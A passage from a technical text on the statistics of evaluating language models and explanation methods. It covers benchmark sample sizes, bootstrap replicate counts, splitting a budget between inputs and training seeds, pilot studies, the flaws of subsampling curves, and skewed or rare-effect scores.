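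Miller works through a similar case for benchmarks, with two models whose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. He calculates that detecting a difference of 0.03 takes 969 questions, and so advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The correct number is 727, because the variance of the difference under these assumptions is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses. His 969 would be right for a correlation of one third, and with no correlation n would be 1,454. For benchmarks, 1,000 is a fair default, but an analyst who can estimate the correlation should use it.

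With many comparisons, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate equally among them. Ten components form 45 pairs, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.26 and the required number of prompts from 503 to about 1,080. The 80% chance of detection still applies to each pair separately, so detecting all 45 differences at once would take more prompts. The required number grows slowly with further comparisons. Testing all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small against zero raises the multiplier only to 4.81, which requires about four times as many prompts as a single such test.

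### Prompts that share a template

All these formulas count independent units. When prompts share templates, the effective number of units (n divided by the design effect) must reach the number the formula gives. If an analyst needs 385 and the correlation ρ within a template is 0.2, 50 prompts per template would require 84 templates and 4,200 prompts, while five per template would require 139 templates but only 695 prompts. The effective number cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, so at ρ = 0.2 ten templates are equivalent to at most 50 independent prompts, however many prompts each supplies.

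Kaplan cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. An analyst who planned a study from these standard errors would need 2.8 to 6.3 times as many units as the formula gives.

### Replicates

Raising B, the number of replicates, reduces only simulation error, which is the difference between the computed interval and the one that infinitely many replicates would give. If the replicates are roughly normal, their standard deviation has a relative error of about 1/√(2B). The 2.5th percentile is noisier. The share of replicates below it has a standard error of √(0.025 · 0.975/B), and dividing by the height of the standard normal curve at that point, 0.0584, gives the percentile a standard error of 2.67/√B times the replicates' standard deviation.

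| B | Error in the standard error | Error in a percentile endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 0.19 standard errors |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.08 standard errors |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.03 standard errors |

Simulation error is larger for an interval endpoint in a long tail. For the telephone repair times, whose percentile interval was 10.1 to 25.4, Hesterberg reports simulation errors of 0.066 at the lower end and 0.141 at the upper end with 10,000 replicates.

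Hesterberg recommends 10,000 replicates for routine use and 15,000 when accuracy matters, arguing that two people who analyse the same data should get the same answer. With 15,000 replicates, the share of the bootstrap distribution beyond a computed endpoint is between 2.25% and 2.75% in 95% of runs. An interval built from the standard error needs only about 5,000 replicates for similar accuracy. Using fewer replicates doesn't necessarily lower coverage, since some intervals come out too long and others too short, but this variation is unrelated to the data.

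This standard is easy to meet when a replicate is a weighted average of stored scores, but it is too strict when every replicate requires training a model. The endpoint varies by about one standard error from sample to sample, so the additional variation of 0.08 standard errors from using 1,000 replicates hardly matters. To estimate a standard error, 200 replicates are enough. A rough ranking can take even fewer; Xiang and colleagues found the strong signals with ten refits.

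Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more bootstrap replicates. With 45 comparisons, the lower limit of a percentile interval is the 0.056th percentile, and on average only about half a replicate out of 1,000 falls below it. The analyst can use 50,000 replicates or, if the replicates look normally distributed, set the limits 3.26 bootstrap standard errors from the estimate.

More replicates cannot make up for too few examples. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 resamples for every accuracy they report in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. The intervals were about ±1.3 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 questions and ±13.3 points on a science benchmark with 45. They list the science result among their method's clearest gains, but the rise in accuracy from 22.2% to 28.9% amounts to three more correct answers.

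Rerunning an explainer has the same limitation, because it repeats only the explainer's random steps. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) varied the number of runs of LIME, SHAP and DiCE, which searches for small input changes that would alter a prediction. The stability scores changed little, although five runs exaggerated the distances between features on one dataset. On two other datasets, SHAP got a perfect score because its results were almost identical in every run.

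### Dividing the budget between inputs and training runs

Suppose the target is the average score over both inputs and training seeds, and the analyst scores the same n inputs with each of R trained models. The variance of the estimate is approximately

σ_x²/n + σ_seed²/R

σ_x² is the variance across inputs of the score averaged over seeds, and σ_seed² is the variance across models of the score averaged over inputs. Adding inputs reduces only the first term. The table gives standard errors for σ_x = 0.40 and σ_seed = 0.10.

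| Training runs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| 25 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.020 |

With one model, a hundred times as many inputs lower the standard error by only 7%. Four more training runs nearly halve it.

If a training run costs c_R and an additional input costs c_n, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

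n/R = (σ_x/σ_seed) · √(c_R/c_n)

In the example, σ_x is four times σ_seed. If a training run costs as much as 10,000 inputs, the best split is 400 inputs per run. The formula assumes that collecting an input costs much more than scoring it with each model.

Variation between training runs can also be the larger source of uncertainty. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in initial weights and data order. They measured gender bias in how systems built on each copy matched pronouns to 60 occupations. The bias score, a correlation with employment statistics, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds, so a study of one copy could have found either weak or strong bias.

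To account for error from both seeds and test examples, Sellam and colleagues resample each separately with replacement and average over every combination. They prove that this works for averages when there are many seeds and many examples. A further error term, for examples whose scores depend on the seed, shrinks like 1/(nR) and soon becomes negligible.

The study used the method to compare two ways of reducing the bias with extra training text in which pronouns had been swapped. Training from scratch on this text gave an average bias of 0.192, and adding it at the end of training gave 0.256. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when only seeds were resampled, 0.053 when only occupations were, and 0.132 when both were. The first two p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.027 and 0.042, which combine to 0.050 and give a p-value of about 0.10. This is close to the reported 0.132,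 given that each p-value comes from only 1,000 replicates. The study needed more occupations because they contributed more of the variance, and even an unlimited number of trained models would have left the p-value near 0.05.

To rank two features by their average importance across retrained models, *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends 2.71 · σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true difference between the features' average importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. The constant is 1.645², which makes the ranking correct 95% of the time. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. An 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference requires 7.85 · σ²/Δ² models, or 32 in the same case.

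According to the same paper, 25 models are enough to bring the rate of wrong orderings below 1%. For normal errors, this is true only if Δ is at least 0.47σ. Training more models doesn't help when two features are equally important on average, because they have no correct order.

The paper also proposes testing differences with as few as five models. With five models, the multiplier should be 2.78, from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. A multiplier of 1.96 would make equally important features appear different 12% of the time.

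### A pilot study

The formulas need a CV or a standard deviation that the analyst seldom knows in advance. A pilot study can supply it.

1. Draw about 50 independent units. If the prompts come from templates, draw whole templates, as Miller advises for clustered questions, so that the pilot also gives an estimate of ρ.
2. Compute the scores and estimate the CV, or σ_d for a comparison.
3. Calculate n for the question at hand, and multiply by the design effect if there are clusters.
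4. Collect n fresh units and compute the interval.
5. Check whether the interval is as narrow as planned. For a ranking or a circuit, also split the fresh data into two halves and compare the results.

Suppose a pilot of 50 prompts has a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.36, for a CV of 1.2. Measuring the mean to within 10% would then take 554 prompts. But the pilot's CV has a relative error of about 20% even for normal data, and the required number of prompts grows with the square of the CV. If the true CV is 20% higher, at 1.44, the analyst needs about 800 prompts, so it is safer to plan for 800.

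Fresh data matter most when the pilot also determined which components to study. High pilot scores are partly due to chance, so reusing the pilot data biases the estimates for components selected on those scores upward. If the pilot was used only to estimate σ, including its data does little harm.

### Subsampling curves

Some researchers instead choose a sample size by drawing subsets of increasing size from their data, ranking the features on each subset, and plotting how often the ranking agrees with the one from the full sample. The size at which the curve levels off looks sufficient.

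The flaw is that the subsets and the full sample share data. Take two features with exactly equal importance. Two independent samples put them in the same order only half the time, whatever their size. A random subset of m units out of N, however, agrees with the full sample with probability

½ + arcsin(√(m/N))/π

if the errors are normal. That is 75% for half of the data, 90% for nine tenths and 100% for all of it. The curve rises to perfect agreement about an order that does not exist.

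*φ-Table* (2025) compares SHAP rankings from 50, 100 and 300 observations with a reference ranking from up to 600, and finds the rankings already stable at small sample sizes. If the smaller samples came from the same observations as the reference, some of that agreement was due to the overlap.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ranked types of explanation by how well they served their users, with 14 AI models standing in for the human participants of five earlier studies. They then resampled the models' responses and checked how many pairwise orderings matched those from the full data. On average, 93.4% matched at n = 100 and 96.7% at n = 300. They suggest 100 units as a starting budget, but call it a heuristic rather than a validated requirement.

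One of the five studies has only 26 blocks of responses per model, so a resample of 300 uses each block about 11 times. If two explanations are equally good, a resample of m blocks drawn with replacement from N will rank them in the same order as the full data with probability ½ + arcsin(√(m/(m + N)))/π. With 26 blocks, this is 85% at m = 100 and 91% at m = 300, so much of the reported agreement could have arisen even if the explanations did not really differ. The curve also measures agreement with each model's own ranking, not with the human one. Gemma 4 31B converged fastest, but its average correlation with the human rankings was 0.60, slightly below the average of 0.65 for all 14 models.

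Comparing rankings from separate halves of the data avoids the error that rankings share when they are computed from the same examples, but it can only test sample sizes up to N/2. If two features are equally important, the halves will agree on their order only 50% of the time, however large the sample.

More generally, Kenny and colleagues advise continuing to sample until the intervals settle the comparisons of interest, while correcting for repeated checks. Without this correction, an analyst who checks a 95% interval after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as it excludes zero will find a nonexistent effect about 14% of the time.

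### Fewer than 20 units, or a few very large scores

When n is below about 20 and the analyst can't get more data, the percentile interval is a poor choice. Its coverage is only about 90% for ten normal scores. The t interval is better for a mean. For other statistics, the analyst can use Hesterberg's expanded percentiles, which put the lower limit at the 0.10th percentile with five units, the 1.59th with 20 and the 2.26th with 80. Percentiles this extreme need at least 10,000 replicates, and the interval is still unreliable with five units.

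A sample this small can also be printed in full. Of the ten patching scores used throughout, eight are positive, one is zero and one is negative. The sign test's p-value, the probability that fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as eight to one, is 0.039. This supports the claim that the component's effect is more often positive than negative, and it requires no assumption about the size of the largest effects.

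Skewed scores need much larger samples. Hesterberg rejects the common rule that 30 observations are enough for a t interval. The requirement, about 5,000 for an exponential distribution, grows with the squared skewness, so a skewness of 5 takes about 30,000. The studentized bootstrap needs far fewer. So does a t interval with a correction for skewness,

x̄ + (s/√n) · [κ(1 + 2t²) ± t], where κ = skewness/(6√n)

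which needs about 220 observations in the exponential case. With 20 observations and a skewness of 2, it extends 1.4 standard errors below the mean and 2.8 above.

Sample-size formulas don't help if the sample misses the units that matter. Suppose a component has no effect on 99% of prompts, while on the other 1% its effect averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5. The overall mean is 0.10 and the CV is about 11, so measuring the mean to within 10% takes nearly 48,000 random prompts. A pilot of 50 has a 61% chance of including none of the rare prompts, and then every score and every bootstrap replicate is zero.

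The median would be stable here, but it is zero and does not estimate the mean. If the researcher can recognise the rare prompts, it is better to sample them separately. The effect's CV among these prompts is only 0.5, so 97 of them are enough to measure their average effect to within 10%. Multiplying that average by their share of all prompts gives the overall mean. The researcher can estimate the share by counting such prompts in a large collection, without patching any of them.
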